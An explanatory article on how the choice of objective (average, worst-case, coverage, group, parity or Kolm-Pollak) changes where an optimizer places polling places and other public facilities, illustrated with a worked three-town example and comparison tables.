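# Choosing Fair Objectives for AI Systems That Allocate Public Services

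## What does it mean to give an optimizer an objective for a public service?

Governments have to decide where to put polling places, clinics, fire stations and schools. Since the 1960s they have been able to compute an answer using facility location, a branch of applied mathematics. A planner describes the people who need the service, the available sites and the limits on spending. An optimizer, software that searches the possible plans for the one with the best score, then returns a list of sites. That score is called the objective, and the software tries to make it as small or as large as possible. The objective might be the average journey, the longest journey or the gap between two groups' journeys, and the choice can change which neighbourhoods get the sites, even with the same budget.

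Elections pose the problem on a large scale because someone has to choose every voting location. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), a summary of a federal survey of election offices, counts 95,815 voting locations across 6,461 local jurisdictions in the 2024 general election.

### The parts of an optimization model

Suppose a county has 90 suitable buildings and enough money to open 30 of them. Its model has four parts: decisions, data, constraints and an objective.

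The decisions are whatever the software may change. *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* (Horton, Logan and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form. Each building has a variable that equals 1 if the county opens it and 0 if it does not. Each pairing of a neighbourhood with a building has another variable, which equals 1 if the neighbourhood's residents go to that building. For a county with 90 possible buildings and 400 neighbourhoods, the model contains 90 opening variables and 36,000 assignment variables.

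The data are the facts the planner supplies and the software treats as fixed, chiefly the population of each neighbourhood and its distance from each building. The planner must use judgement even here, since they may count all residents or only registered voters, and may measure distance in a straight line, by road or by bus timetable.

Constraints are conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. Horton and colleagues' basic model has three: a plan must open exactly the chosen number of sites, send nobody to a closed site, and assign every neighbourhood to exactly one site. A real county would add more, such as step-free entry or at least one polling place in every town.

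The objective ranks the plans that meet the constraints. There are about 6.7 × 10²³ ways to pick 30 buildings from 90, and a computer scoring a billion per second would take about 21 million years to score them all. Solvers avoid this by proving that whole groups of plans cannot score better than the best one found so far, and skipping them. Horton and colleagues used this kind of software to handle a model of New York City with more than 200 million variables. The same solver will work on any objective the planner can write in the right mathematical form, and it does not check whether the objective is sensible.

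A planner can often treat the same concern either as part of the objective or as a constraint. *Optimal Consolidation of Polling Locations*, a paper on how to merge polling places, minimises the extra distance that voters must travel to their new site. It treats waiting as a constraint, requiring that most voters wait no longer than a preset limit, such as 30 minutes. Once waits fall under the limit, shortening them further does not improve a plan's score, so a plan with typical waits of 25 minutes beats one with waits of five minutes if it saves voters a few yards of travel. The constraint also makes the problem harder. The paper includes a proof that even finding a plan that meets all the conditions is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

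### How American election offices assign polling places

*Helping America Vote* (National Conference of State Legislatures and U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 2025) describes three arrangements for Election Day. Most voters must use the polling place for their precinct, the small voting district in which they live. Some jurisdictions have several precincts vote in one larger building. Others run vote centers, where any voter in the jurisdiction can use any site. Early in-person voting often follows the vote-center pattern, sometimes with a single site at the central election office.

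As of January 2026, 21 states and Washington, D.C. allowed vote centers on Election Day, and 47 states and D.C. allowed early in-person voting, according to national figures in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Vermont Profile* (2026). Most voters no longer vote in person on Election Day. In 2024, about 37% did so, 35% voted in person earlier and 30% voted by mail, according to the Commission, whose figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of gaps in the data.

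In a precinct system, the county tells each neighbourhood where to vote, so the model's assignment variables are instructions. With vote centers, voters choose, and many may prefer a site near work or on the way to school. The modeller's assignment is then only a guess about behaviour, usually that everyone goes to the nearest open site. If the guess is wrong, the site beside a big employer can fill up even though the model shows spare capacity.

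State law usually fixes the opening hours and the kinds of building that qualify, and sometimes the number of sites. Local officials choose the buildings. Under Arizona State Legislature's *16-411. Designation of election precincts and polling places*, for example, each county's elected board of supervisors draws the precincts and designates a polling place in each one at least 20 days before a general or primary election. The board may combine precincts, or authorise vote centers by resolution. The secretary of state sets the maximum wait.

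Authority can still be unclear. News From The States has reported repeated clashes over who controls early voting in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, between the board of supervisors and the separately elected county recorder. In a February 2026 letter, *County Recorder Response to MCBOS Letter Regarding Early In-Person Voting*, Recorder Justin Heap complained that the board's elections director had spent months on a site plan without involving him, and then asked him to approve it within days.

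### Why "good access" is not yet an objective

Nobody in that dispute argued for bad access, but an optimizer needs a number to rank one plan above another. Legal language seldom supplies one. The Arizona State Legislature requires a "convenient number" of precincts and, where a board consolidates because many people vote early, a "reasonable and adequate number" of polling places. A board can debate what those words mean, but they do not give a solver a quantity to compute. One clause in the same statute is nearly an objective. If an emergency voting center becomes unavailable, its replacement must be as close to the original as possible. A computer could minimise the distance between the two buildings, but that is not the distance that any voter travels.

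Heap's letter relies on both the number of residents per early voting site and the distance they must travel. Tempe, with about 180,000 people, would get three sites, or one for every 60,000 residents, while Mesa, with about 500,000, would get one. Mesa's site would also be in the far southeast corner of the city, so most residents would apparently have to travel more than ten miles. Both numbers seem to measure access, but optimizing for each could lead to different plans. Adding a second site next door to the first would halve Mesa's residents per site but make almost nobody's trip much shorter. Moving the single site to the middle of the city would shorten most trips without changing the number of residents per site.

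The letter is one side's case in a political fight, not a neutral description of the county's plan. ABC15's *Maricopa County recorder said Board of Supervisors lied about early voting* reported that in a later round of that fight, over a list of potential locations, Heap cut columns from the spreadsheet he posted online.

Kentucky's Secretary of State, Michael Adams, worried that counties were closing too many polling sites and proposed yet another measure. He told reporters that the law should cap how many thousand voters one location may serve, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Many Kentucky counties are consolidating polling sites, raising concerns about access* (2023). The standard, he said, "can't be sort of, 'I know it when I see it.'" His cap would set a clear limit on load, the number of voters assigned to a polling place, but a county could meet it with every site in the same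 town.

After choosing miles as the measure, the planner would still have to combine thousands of separate journeys into one score, by taking their average, their maximum or the difference between groups.

### Travel time and waiting time

Voters spend time travelling to a polling site and waiting there, and different decisions control each. Travel time depends on where the sites are, the roads and buses, and whether the voter has a car. Waiting time depends on how many people arrive at once and how quickly the site can process them.

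Suppose a check-in desk handles 60 voters an hour and 90 people arrive between 5 and 6 p.m. At 6 p.m., 30 people are still in line, and the last of them will wait half an hour. That is the longest wait the Presidential Commission on Election Administration considered acceptable, and Macht (2026) still gives election officials this benchmark in *Improving the In-Person Voting Experience*. A second desk would eliminate the line if the booths and scanners kept up, but moving the building a mile closer to those voters would not shorten it.

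Most voters wait less than 30 minutes. Macht reports that 11% of Election Day voters waited longer than that in 2024, down from 14% in 2020. Among early voters, 15% did, down from 21%, according to the MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *How We Voted in 2024* (2025).

With a fixed number of staff and machines, reducing travel time can increase waiting time. Thirty sites with two desks each give shorter journeys than fifteen sites with four. But the larger sites handle a sudden rush better, because a desk is less likely to sit idle in one building while a line forms in another.

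*Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities* (2022), a study of polling places in Florida and North Carolina, points out that many people can vote only before or after work, so the drive and the line have to fit into the same short window. In Smart Cities Dive's *UCLA study illustrates time is more important than distance* (2024), the UCLA mathematician Mason Porter criticizes policies that count the percentage of people who live within some distance of a site, calling such measures "naive and arbitrary". His group added travel and waiting times together and used a technique from topology, the mathematics of shape, to look for holes in a city's coverage. Adding the two times assumes that a minute of travel is as bad as a minute of waiting. A planner may weight them differently, but the weight then becomes part of the objective.

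Planners often have no forecast of waiting time, so they use load, which they can calculate before anyone votes. Load is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and it doesn't account for a site's capacity. A site with 3,000 voters and six desks has 500 voters per desk, while a site with 1,500 voters and two desks has 750 and probably a longer line.

### Where AI comes in

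AI can search for a plan, predict the data, or write the model itself. The evidence for these uses in real public services is uneven.

The solver's job is to search, and the record is clearest for this task. The Center for Inclusive Democracy at the University of Southern California built a siting tool that scores every square of a map grid and picks the best locations for the number of sites a county enters. GreenInfo Network's *Optimizing Vote Center Placement*, an account by the mapping organisation that worked on the tool, reports that the analysis grew to cover nearly 400 counties in ten states. It also quotes Sacramento County's registrar, who said that officials and community groups had used the tool to identify facilities for the 2018 and 2020 elections. The developers' own notes, the California Civic Engagement Project's *More Information on the Purpose of this tool*, present its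 maps as a supplement to local knowledge. Los Angeles County's *GIS Empowers LA County Vote Center Placement* says the county also used mapping software to place its vote centers, with weights that came from a structured consultation. Optimization can also help allocate equipment. The Engineering for Democracy Institute's *Satellite Election Office Resource Allocation* describes work with a US county in 2020 to decide how many machines each satellite office needed. These accounts come from the people who built or used the tools, so they are good evidence that counties used them but weak evidence that voters fared better as a result.

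Other siting algorithms have so far been used only in research. *Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities* tested several that could choose polling places from among schools, libraries and existing sites. In Florida, the new locations would have shortened the distance to the polls for every group and narrowed the differences between groups.

A learned model is a program that finds patterns in past records and uses them to estimate, say, turnout at each site or driving time at rush hour. The optimizer takes these estimates as data, so an error in them can move a polling place even when the objective is sound. Election offices already forecast demand, mostly without learned models. Arizona's method for reducing waits must take account of past ballots, early voters, current registration and staffing, none of which requires machine learning. Most of the free planning tools that Macht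 describes use methods from industrial engineering, such as queueing theory and simulation. Learned models are more likely to enter indirectly, through commercial mapping services that use them to predict travel times.

A language model can take on the third job. When an official asks for 30 polling places with good access for everyone, the model writes the variables, constraints and objective as code, runs a solver and returns a map. Current systems can write such code easily, but the evidence on how well they choose the objective comes mainly from research, not election offices. Officials may already be using them more than has been documented, because trying a chatbot requires no procurement contract.

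Somebody had to write down the objective for a conventional solver, even if voters never saw it, but an official who uses a language model may not know that there was a choice to make. Residents see only the result. In Arizona the board must publish its list of polling places, but section 16-411 does not require it to publish the measure used to produce the list. Residents cannot tell from thirty addresses whether the county minimised the average journey, the longest one or something else. The map of any such plan also doesn't show who chose the measure or whether anyone else could see that choice.

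## How do average, worst-case and group objectives place a facility differently?

In this invented example, one hundred people live in three towns along a straight road, and their county can afford one polling place. Sixty live at km 0, thirty at km 4 and ten at km 20. The residents of km 0 belong to group X and everyone else belongs to group Y. These might be two ethnic groups or two income groups. The polling place can go in a building at km 0, km 4 or km 10.

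| Site | Average journey | Longest journey | Group X average | Group Y average | Gap between groups | People within 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| km 0 | 3.2 km | 20 km | 0 km | 8 km | 8 km | 90 |
| km 4 | 4.0 km | 16 km | 4 km | 4 km | 0 km | 90 |
| km 10 | 8.8 km | 10 km | 10 km | 7 km | 3 km | 0 |

A facility at km 0 gives the shortest average journey. At km 10, it gives the shortest maximum journey, with nobody travelling more than 10 km. At km 4, it gives the shortest average journey for the worse-off group, with neither group averaging more than 4 km. The fairest site cannot be determined mathematically, and Blanco and Gázquez (2022), in *Fairness in maximal covering location problems*, note that researchers have never agreed on one principle of fairness.

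In the formulas below, d(i) is the distance from person i to the nearest open site, and n is the number of people.

### The average objective

The average objective, which researchers call the p-median problem, is to choose p sites that minimise

(1/n) × Σ d(i)

The average objective adds up everyone's distance to a facility and divides by the number of people. S. L. Hakimi introduced the single-site version in 1964 in *Optimum Locations of Switching Centers and the Absolute Centers and Medians*, which dealt with communication networks and highway police stations. A year later he extended it to any number of sites in *Optimum Distribution of Switching Centers in a Communication Network*.

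Km 0 gives the smallest total distance because most people live there. If the county moved the building one kilometre up the road, 60 people would travel a kilometre further and at most 40 would travel a kilometre less, so the total would rise. The same is true of every further kilometre. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (2026) gives the general rule that when people live along a line, the total distance is smallest at the home of the median person, who is in the middle when everyone is ordered by location. Here the 50th and 51st residents both live at km 0.

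Minimizing average distance can leave a small group very far from the facility. If the smallest town were at km 200 instead of km 20, km 0 would still have the best average, and the town's ten residents would have to travel 200 km. A public vote would not help them. *Outcomes of voting and planning in single facility location problems* (1985) compares the planner's median with a Condorcet point, which is a location such that no other location is closer to a majority of users. In this example both are at km 0, because the 60 residents there would vote for the building in their own town.

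People who defend the average objective say that a kilometre counts the same whoever travels it. Moving the site from km 0 to km 10 would shorten the journeys of the ten most remote residents by 100 km in total and lengthen everyone else's by 660 km. A utilitarian, who judges a policy by the sum of its benefits and harms, would reject the move. A planner who does so has not favoured km 0 over km 20, since each resident's kilometres counted equally. The economist John Harsanyi argued similarly in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being any member of a society would choose the arrangement with the best average. Someone with an equal chance of being any of these 100 residents could expect a journey of 3.2 km with the site at km 0, and 8.8 km with the site at km 10.

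The argument assumes that every kilometre is an equal burden for everyone, but the twentieth could be the one that keeps somebody at home. If the county uses the average objective for its polling place, clinic and library, the residents of km 20 lose all three times because the population map is the same each time. Harsanyi's random person draws a place in the county only once, so a bad draw applies to all three facilities.

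### The worst-case objective

The worst-case objective, or p-center problem, is to choose p sites that minimise

max d(i)

The worst-case objective is the longest distance anyone has to travel. Hakimi's 1964 paper introduced it too. He showed that the best switching center always lies at a junction of the network, while the best police station may lie partway along a road. The best site here is km 10, where nobody lives, because it is halfway between the two end towns. The town at km 4 doesn't affect the answer, and wouldn't even if it had 3,000 residents.

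Operations researchers have long used the maximum as their main measure of equity, according to *Intra-facility equity in discrete and continuous p-facility location problems* (Blanco, Marín and Puerto, 2022). *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games* (2026) reports that the same objective is called individual fairness in the study of facility location games, where residents may misreport their addresses to pull a site closer.

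The moral case for the worst-case objective usually starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who did not know their own place in society would accept inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged. Location theorists have borrowed his name, as in the subtitle of *Outcomes of voting and planning*, "Condorcet, Weber and Rawls locations". On this view, the county must justify its choice to the person with the most to complain about. If the building is at km 0, a resident of km 20 can point out that nobody else travels more than 4 km, but if it is at km 10, anyone who asks for a different site is asking somebody else to travel further.

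Harsanyi objected in 1975 that such a rule gives the worst-off person absolute priority, however little that person gains and however much others lose. If only one person lived at km 20 instead of ten, km 10 would still be the best site under this rule. The other 90 residents would travel an extra 660 km in total so that one person could save 10 km.

Rawls's answer does not help a county planner. He wrote that the principle was meant for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. His least advantaged people were also those with the poorest prospects in life, not those with the longest drive. The resident at km 20 may own a ranch and two cars, while somebody at km 0 has no car and cannot walk far. The worst-case objective would move the building ten kilometres away from the second person to shorten the first person's drive. Binns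 (2017) asks whether fairness should mean an equal chance of a benefit or the least harm to the least advantaged. A planner who chooses the second answer still has to define disadvantage, and distance alone is a weak test of it.

A worst-case objective can also place most sites poorly when a county opens many of them. Suppose a county opens 30 sites, and one isolated house is 40 km from the nearest suitable building. Every plan that opens that building and leaves nobody else more than 40 km from a site gets the same score of 40, so the solver may choose one that places the other 29 sites badly. Horton and colleagues criticise the p-center model because a plan can protect the worst-off resident and still serve most of the community poorly.

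One remedy is to leave a few people out of the score. *Facility Location and k-Median with Fair Outliers* (2025) does this for the average objective and caps how many people a planner may leave out of each community. If the county could leave out any ten residents when it measured the longest journey, it would leave out the town at km 20, and all ten would come from group Y. If it could leave out only five from each group, five residents of km 20 would still count, and km 10 would still be the best site.

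### Coverage within a set distance

Many public standards are promises to bring people within a certain distance of a service. In 1974 Church and ReVelle, in *The Maximal Covering Location Problem*, turned this into an objective: choose p sites that maximise

the number of people with d(i) ≤ S

where S is the distance the planner considers acceptable. They had in mind a decision maker who could not afford to bring everyone within S and wanted to reach as many people as possible. They were frank that this was a "surrogate", or proxy, for the real aims of a public service. In one of their test cases, a network of 55 places and 640 people, seven facilities covered 633 people. Covering the last seven people took two more facilities, and a budget office would be tempted to stop at seven.

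Coverage makes most sense when the benefit drops sharply at the limit, as it may when an ambulance arrives too late. It is also easy to explain to the public. A polling place has no such natural limit, and in the three-town example the result depends heavily on the limit the planner picks. With a limit of 5 km, km 0 and km 4 both cover 90 people, so a solver could return either, even though the choice determines whether 60 people vote in their own town or travel 4 km. With a limit of 3 km, km 0 is the best site, covering 60 people. With a limit of 10 km, km 10 is the best site because it covers everyone. A county that had already chosen a building could therefore look for a limit that justified it.

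Church and ReVelle saw that people beyond the limit, S, might fare very badly, so they proposed a constraint that nobody may be farther away than a second distance, T. If S is 5 km and T is 16 km, km 0 is no longer allowed and km 4 becomes the best site. They considered a plan fairer to the people beyond S the closer T was to S. But if T were 10 km, only the building at km 10 would qualify, and it covers nobody within 5 km.

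### Group and parity objectives

In 2020 two teams independently proposed scoring a plan by its effect on whole groups. Both started from clustering, the task of sorting data points around a few centers, which is mathematically the same as assigning residents to facilities. Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian (2020), in *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations*, had polling places in mind and tested their methods partly on the addresses of North Carolina voters. Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, worked with squared distances. *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering* (2021) credits an earlier study of "robust clustering", from 2010, with the same objective.

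Write A(g) for the average distance travelled by the members of group g. The group objective is to choose p sites that minimise

max A(g)

The group objective is the average distance for the worst-off group. Dividing by group size stops a large group from dominating the score. *Learning-Augmented Facility Location Mechanisms for Envy Ratio* (2025) lists a variant that uses each group's total distance instead, which can make a large group look badly served just because it has more people.

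Km 4 is the best site under this objective. As the building moves from km 0 towards km 4, group X's average rises from 0 and group Y's falls from 8, until they meet at 4. Beyond km 4 both averages rise. Ghadiri and colleagues proved that when a planner can put centers anywhere, the best plan for the worse-off of two groups usually makes the groups equal as well. The exception is when one group stays worse off even with every center in the best place for it. A county that must choose from a list of buildings will rarely get exact equality, because it cannot adjust a site's position.

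Their experiments show how much an ordinary objective can favour one group without anyone intending it. When the standard method grouped records in a census dataset, the error, meaning how poorly a center represents a person's record, was up to 15% higher for women than for men. The average error for Asian and Pacific Islander people was up to four times that for white people. These figures don't measure travel distance, so they don't show how large the problem is at polling places. But the same cause applies there, because a method that minimises an overall average will tend to put centers where the largest group is.

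The moral case for the group objective is that a government should serve its groups equally well, so members of a minority should not tend to have longer trips. With the building at km 0, group X has no journey and group Y travels 8 km on average. Moving the building to km 4 removes this difference and adds only 0.8 km to the overall average. Where a group lives apart because of past discrimination, defenders of the group objective can add that the average objective gives that group worse service today because of that injustice.

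Dividing by group size can overcrowd the sites that serve a large group. Abbasi and colleagues describe two regions of the same shape, one with 100 times the population density of the other, each home to one group. Given four sites, the group objective favours two in each region over three in the crowded region and one in the other. Each site in the crowded region then serves 100 times as many people as a site in the other, so lines at a polling place would be far longer there. They suggest capping the number of people assigned to each site.

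The parity objective is to choose sites that minimise

max A(g) − min A(g)

The parity objective minimises the gap in average distance between the best-served and worst-served groups. Abbasi and colleagues relate it to statistical parity, a test from machine learning that requires a system to produce similar outcomes for different groups. In the three-town example, the gap is zero at km 4, so the group and parity objectives agree. If the building at km 4 closes, they disagree. The group objective favours km 0, where the worse-off group averages 8 km, over km 10, where it averages 10 km. The parity objective favours km 10, where the gap is 3 km instead of 8 km. Choosing km 10 over km 0 raises group X's average by 10 km and lowers group Y's by 1 km.

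Parity can lead to even worse results. Suppose there were also a building at the end of a 20 km side road that leaves the main road at km 4. Both groups would travel an average of 24 km to reach it, so the gap would be zero and the building would score better on parity than km 0 or km 10. But all 100 residents would have a longer journey than with either of those sites.

Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. If equality is what matters, a change that harms some people and helps nobody can count as an improvement, and most people find that hard to accept. Abbasi and colleagues rejected forced equality because a planner can achieve it by serving every group badly. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures in machine learning do this in practice, reaching equality by making every group worse off.

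Egalitarians reply that other things can matter besides equality. Someone can regard the gap as a real harm and still reject the building on the side road because it wastes everybody's time. That is reasonable, but a planner who takes this view needs to model more than the gap, for example by adding a limit on the average journey.

The parity objective is easier to justify for polling places than for clinics, because votes compete with one another. If long journeys keep some of group Y from voting while everyone in group X votes, group Y loses influence over who governs, and this harm comes from the difference between the groups. A patient in group Y who travels 8 km to a clinic, by contrast, is no sicker because group X has one next door. The argument about votes supports equal turnout more directly than equal distance, and it still does not justify making everyone travel 24 km.

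The group objective never favours a plan that makes every group worse off, which is the extreme form of levelling down. If every group's average distance rises, the largest average rises too, so the score gets worse. But the score does not depend on the average distances of better-served groups, as long as they remain better served. Two plans in which the worst-served group averages 8 km are tied, even if the other group averages 0 km in one plan and 7 km in the other.

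Averages can also hide long trips for some people. With the facility at km 4, group Y travels 4 km on average, but thirty of its members do not travel at all and ten, a quarter of the group, travel 16 km. A county could still announce perfect equality between the groups. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) attributes such conflicts to blunt use of fairness measures rather than a clash of principles, and recommends examining the source of the unfairness. For the residents of km 20, it might matter whether they chose a remote home or could not get housing anywhere else.

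The result also depends on how the planner groups the residents, so a planner could use the group objective to justify any of the three sites. If all 100 residents form a single group, the group objective is the same as the average objective, and km 0 is best. If each town is its own group, km 10 is best, because each town's average is its distance from the site. With groups X and Y, km 4 is best.

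Even once the groups are chosen, equal treatment can mean more than one thing. Abbasi and colleagues also consider comparing each group's average distance with the best average it could get if the planner served that group alone. That best average is zero for group X and 4 km for group Y, whose homes are spread out. The two sites then tie, because each gives one group its best average and leaves the other 4 km above its own (group Y at km 0, group X at km 4). Km 4 is the equal choice only if the county should make up for group Y's scattered homes, and many people would say that it should. Abbasi and colleagues argue informally that a plan can rarely satisfy both meanings unless the groups have the same best average.

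A planner can compare individuals instead of dividing people into groups. Blanco and colleagues describe an "envy" objective that adds up the differences between people's journey lengths. In their example, six people live at points 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 and 14 on a line, and the planner opens two sites. Opening sites at 2 and 14 or at 4 and 10 gives the smallest possible total distance, 11, and a longest journey of 4, so the two plans tie on both the average and worst-case objectives. The envy objective favours 4 and 10, where the differences between all pairs of people add up to 29 instead of 33. It can therefore break a tie without increasing total distance. Used alone, it is open to the levelling-down objection, because lengthening everyone's journey by the same amount leaves the differences unchanged.

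### Distance relative to the neighbourhood

All of these objectives treat 5 km in a city and 5 km in farmland as the same. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019), in *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, argue that they are not, because rural residents expect to travel further and people in dense, poor neighbourhoods are less likely to have a car. With n people and k sites, each site serves n/k people on average. They define a person's neighbourhood radius, r(i), as the radius of the smallest circle around that person's home that contains at least n/k people. Their objective is to minimise

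max d(i)/r(i)

A score of 1 means that everyone has a site within their own neighbourhood radius.

If the county opens only one site, everyone's neighbourhood has to contain all 100 people, so the idea adds little. It matters more if the county can open two of its three buildings, because a neighbourhood then needs only 50 people. Its radius is zero for the 60 people at km 0, 4 km for those at km 4 and 20 km for those at km 20. On the worst-case objective, opening the buildings at km 0 and km 10 ties with opening those at km 4 and km 10, since the longest journey is 10 km either way. The neighbourhood measure rules out the second plan because the town at km 0 has more than enough people to fill a site of its own, yet they would have to travel 4 km.

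Jung and colleagues also give a simple method that never scores worse than 2. It opens a site at the home of the person with the smallest radius, crosses off everyone whose distance from that site is no more than their own radius plus the site's, and repeats with the people who remain. The circles around the chosen homes never overlap and each contains at least n/k people, so the method opens at most k sites. Everyone crossed off has a radius at least as large as the site's, so they live within twice their own radius of it. In tests on addresses in Fairfax County, Virginia, and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a refined version of the method did better on this measure than standard algorithms and spread people more evenly between sites.

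The standard's weakness is that it accepts long journeys for remote people. If the county opened facilities at km 0 and km 4, the residents of km 20 would travel 16 km, but their ratio would be only 0.8, well within the standard. If they lived at km 200, their radius would grow to 200 km and the standard would accept a journey of that length. People's expectations are a poor guide to their needs, especially for a rural resident who cannot drive.

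### How hard the best plan is to find

With one site and three buildings, a planner can score every option. With many sites, the average, worst-case, group and neighbourhood objectives are all NP-hard, so no known method always finds the best placement quickly. Theorists therefore look for fast methods with a guarantee, such as that the average will never be more than twice the best possible.

The average objective has the longest history. *Iterative Randomized Rounding for k-Median in General and Euclidean Metrics* (Byrka, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first guarantee of this kind was a factor of 6⅔, and that a series of papers brought it down to just above 2. Guaranteeing a factor below about 1.736 is NP-hard. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of results from an internal model, including a method that can get arbitrarily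 close to that limit. Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), who had reached 1.95 by another route, describe the result as optimal in *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I*.

The discovery settles an old theoretical question but will change little for election offices. If the best possible average distance were 3 km, a method guaranteed to come within a factor of 1.736 of it could still produce an average of 5.2 km. Counties can often do better with an ordinary solver, though it may take longer.

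*The price of incrementality in k-center clustering* (Kozma, 2026) describes a greedy method for the worst-case objective that Teofilo Gonzalez published in 1985. It opens the first site anywhere, then places each new site at the home furthest from its nearest open site until the sites run out. The longest journey is never more than twice the best possible. But the method assumes that any home can become a site. When some locations are off limits, as when a county must choose from a list of buildings, no fast method can guarantee better than a factor of 3 unless P = NP. *On the Hardness of Approximation of the Fair k-Center Problem* (2026) builds on this result. Horton and colleagues report that, with exact solvers, the p-center model does not scale to large problems as well as the p-median model.

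Coverage problems were manageable even on 1970s computers. Church and ReVelle allowed solutions with fractions of a facility, which makes the problem much easier to solve. About 80% of the time, the answer still used only whole facilities. They resolved the remaining cases by inspection or by a further search.

A solver can handle the group objective with one extra variable, for the largest group average, and one extra constraint per group. Solvers estimate how low that average could go by solving a relaxed version that allows fractional sites, but Abbasi and colleagues show that with m groups this estimate can be m times too low. *Constant-Factor Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair k-Clustering* (2022) gives a fast method that keeps the worst group's average within about 9.9 times the best possible, provided the planner may open one extra site for each group.

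A planner can also approximate the group objective without new software by weighting each person by one divided by the size of their group and running an ordinary p-median solver. This minimises the sum of the group averages, so with two groups, the worse-off group's average can be up to twice the lowest achievable. The three towns reach that limit. The group averages add up to 8 km at both km 0 and km 4, so the solver may return either, and at km 0 group Y travels 8 km on average instead of 4.

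## Can one objective balance the average against the worst off?

In the three-town example, the average objective puts the polling place at km 0 and the worst-case objective puts it at km 10. Since the 1970s, researchers have proposed objectives that fall between these two. Each requires someone to choose a number that sets how much extra weight long journeys receive.

### Adding the average to the maximum

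The p-centdian, whose name combines "center" and "median", is a weighted sum of the longest journey and the average journey. Halpern introduced it in 1976. The planner chooses p sites that minimise

γ × max d(i) + (1 − γ) × (1/n) × Σ d(i)

where γ is between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 gives the average objective, and setting it to 1 gives the worst-case objective. For the three towns, km 0 is best if γ is below about 0.17, km 4 is best from there to about 0.44, and km 10 is best above that. A county board would struggle to explain why γ should be 0.2 instead of 0.1, yet that change moves the building to another town. Horton and colleagues make the same criticism. A larger γ gives the maximum more importance, but its exact value has no ready interpretation.

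The p-centdian also doesn't measure how distances vary below the maximum. Horton and colleagues give an example with three people, who travel distances of 0, 80 and 100 under one plan and 40, 40 and 100 under another. Both plans have an average of 60 and a maximum of 100, so they score the same whatever the value of γ, even though the second divides the travel more evenly between the first two people.

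### Weighting journeys by rank

An ordered-median objective can separate those two plans. The planner sorts the journeys from longest to shortest, multiplies each by a weight that depends on its rank, and adds up the results. Equal weights give the average objective, and putting all the weight on the longest journey gives the worst-case objective. The planner could also average only a set number of the longest journeys. In the three-town example, the longest 40 journeys average 8 km if the building is at km 0, 7 km if it is at km 4 and 10 km if it is at km 10, so km 4 is best. If the planner counts only the longest ten, km 10 is best.

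The envy objective, which adds up the differences between people's journeys, also belongs to this family. With six people, the weights from the longest journey to the shortest are 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5. Because some weights are negative, a plan's score improves when the people with the shortest journeys travel further. Blanco and colleagues use the same ordered structure for a narrower kind of envy, in which people compare themselves only with others who use the same site. They reason that these people will meet there and might complain.

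Ordered-median problems are hard to solve because a person's rank depends on the plan. Horton and colleagues cite two recent specialised methods that each solved only about a quarter of their largest test problems within two hours. Those problems had 200 neighbourhoods for one method and 500 for the other. The cities in Horton and colleagues' data average 2,067 census blocks.

### Why a measure of inequality is not enough

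Many location researchers have used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. For journeys, it is the average difference between two people's distances, divided by twice the average distance. It is 0 when everyone travels equally far. In the three-town example, it is 0.75 at km 0, 0.48 at km 4 and 0.10 at km 10.

Every journey to the building on the 20 km side road is 20 km longer than the same person's journey to km 4. The differences between people stay the same, but the higher average cuts the Gini coefficient to 0.08, a sixth of its value at km 4. A planner who minimised the Gini coefficient would choose this building over all three on the main road.

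Researchers have disagreed about whether a score should stay the same when every journey doubles, a property called scale invariance. Blanco and colleagues recount that Erkut proposed axioms for inequality measures in 1993 and found that only the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation met two of them, one of which was scale invariance. The property makes sense for comparing incomes in two currencies. Horton and colleagues instead require the score to change, because doubling everyone's journey makes a public service worse.

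### The Kolm-Pollak equivalent

The Kolm-Pollak equivalent is the single distance that, if everyone faced it, would be judged as bad as the actual unequal distances. Maguire and Sheriff developed it in 2020 for environmental justice research, which compares people's exposure to harms such as pollution. For distances, the formula is

(1/k) × ln[(1/n) × Σ exp(k × d(i))]

where k is greater than 0 and sets the inequality aversion. The exponential makes long journeys count for more, and the logarithm converts the result back into kilometres. With k at 0.1, adding a kilometre to a 20 km journey increases the sum 7.4 times as much as adding a kilometre for someone who lives next door to the site. As k approaches 0, the equivalent approaches the average journey. As k grows, it approaches the longest journey.

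Horton and colleagues apply six tests and report that only the Kolm-Pollak equivalent passes them all:

- **Symmetry:** swapping two people's journeys does not change the score.
- **Population independence:** the number of residents does not affect the score, so a planner can compare a town with a city.
- **Scale dependence:** the score reflects how long the journeys are as well as how much they differ.
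- **Principle of transfers:** shifting some distance from a person with a long journey to a person with a short one improves the score.
- **Mirror property:** plans rank in the same order whether the planner measures a burden or the matching benefit.
- **Separability:** the planner can compare subgroups of the population.

The formula favors km 4 over the side road. Adding 20 km to every journey adds exactly 20 km to the equivalent, so with k at 0.1 the equivalent is 25.25 km for the building on the side road and 5.25 km for the building at km 4. Because the formula is separable, it can also be used to compare groups. With the building at km 4, groups X and Y have the same average journey, but their equivalents are 4.0 km and 6.9 km because ten members of group Y travel 16 km.

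Symmetry is a more debatable requirement. It requires the overall score to be the same whether the ten people at km 20 are wealthy ranchers or a minority that had been kept out of the other towns. A county that thinks the difference matters has to compare the groups' equivalents or add a constraint.

### How the parameter changes the site

This table gives the Kolm-Pollak equivalent of each site in kilometres.

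| Site | k = 0.01 | k = 0.1 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| km 0 | **3.38** | 5.80 | 17.70 |
| km 4 | 4.10 | **5.25** | 13.70 |
| km 10 | 8.82 | 8.96 | **9.65** |

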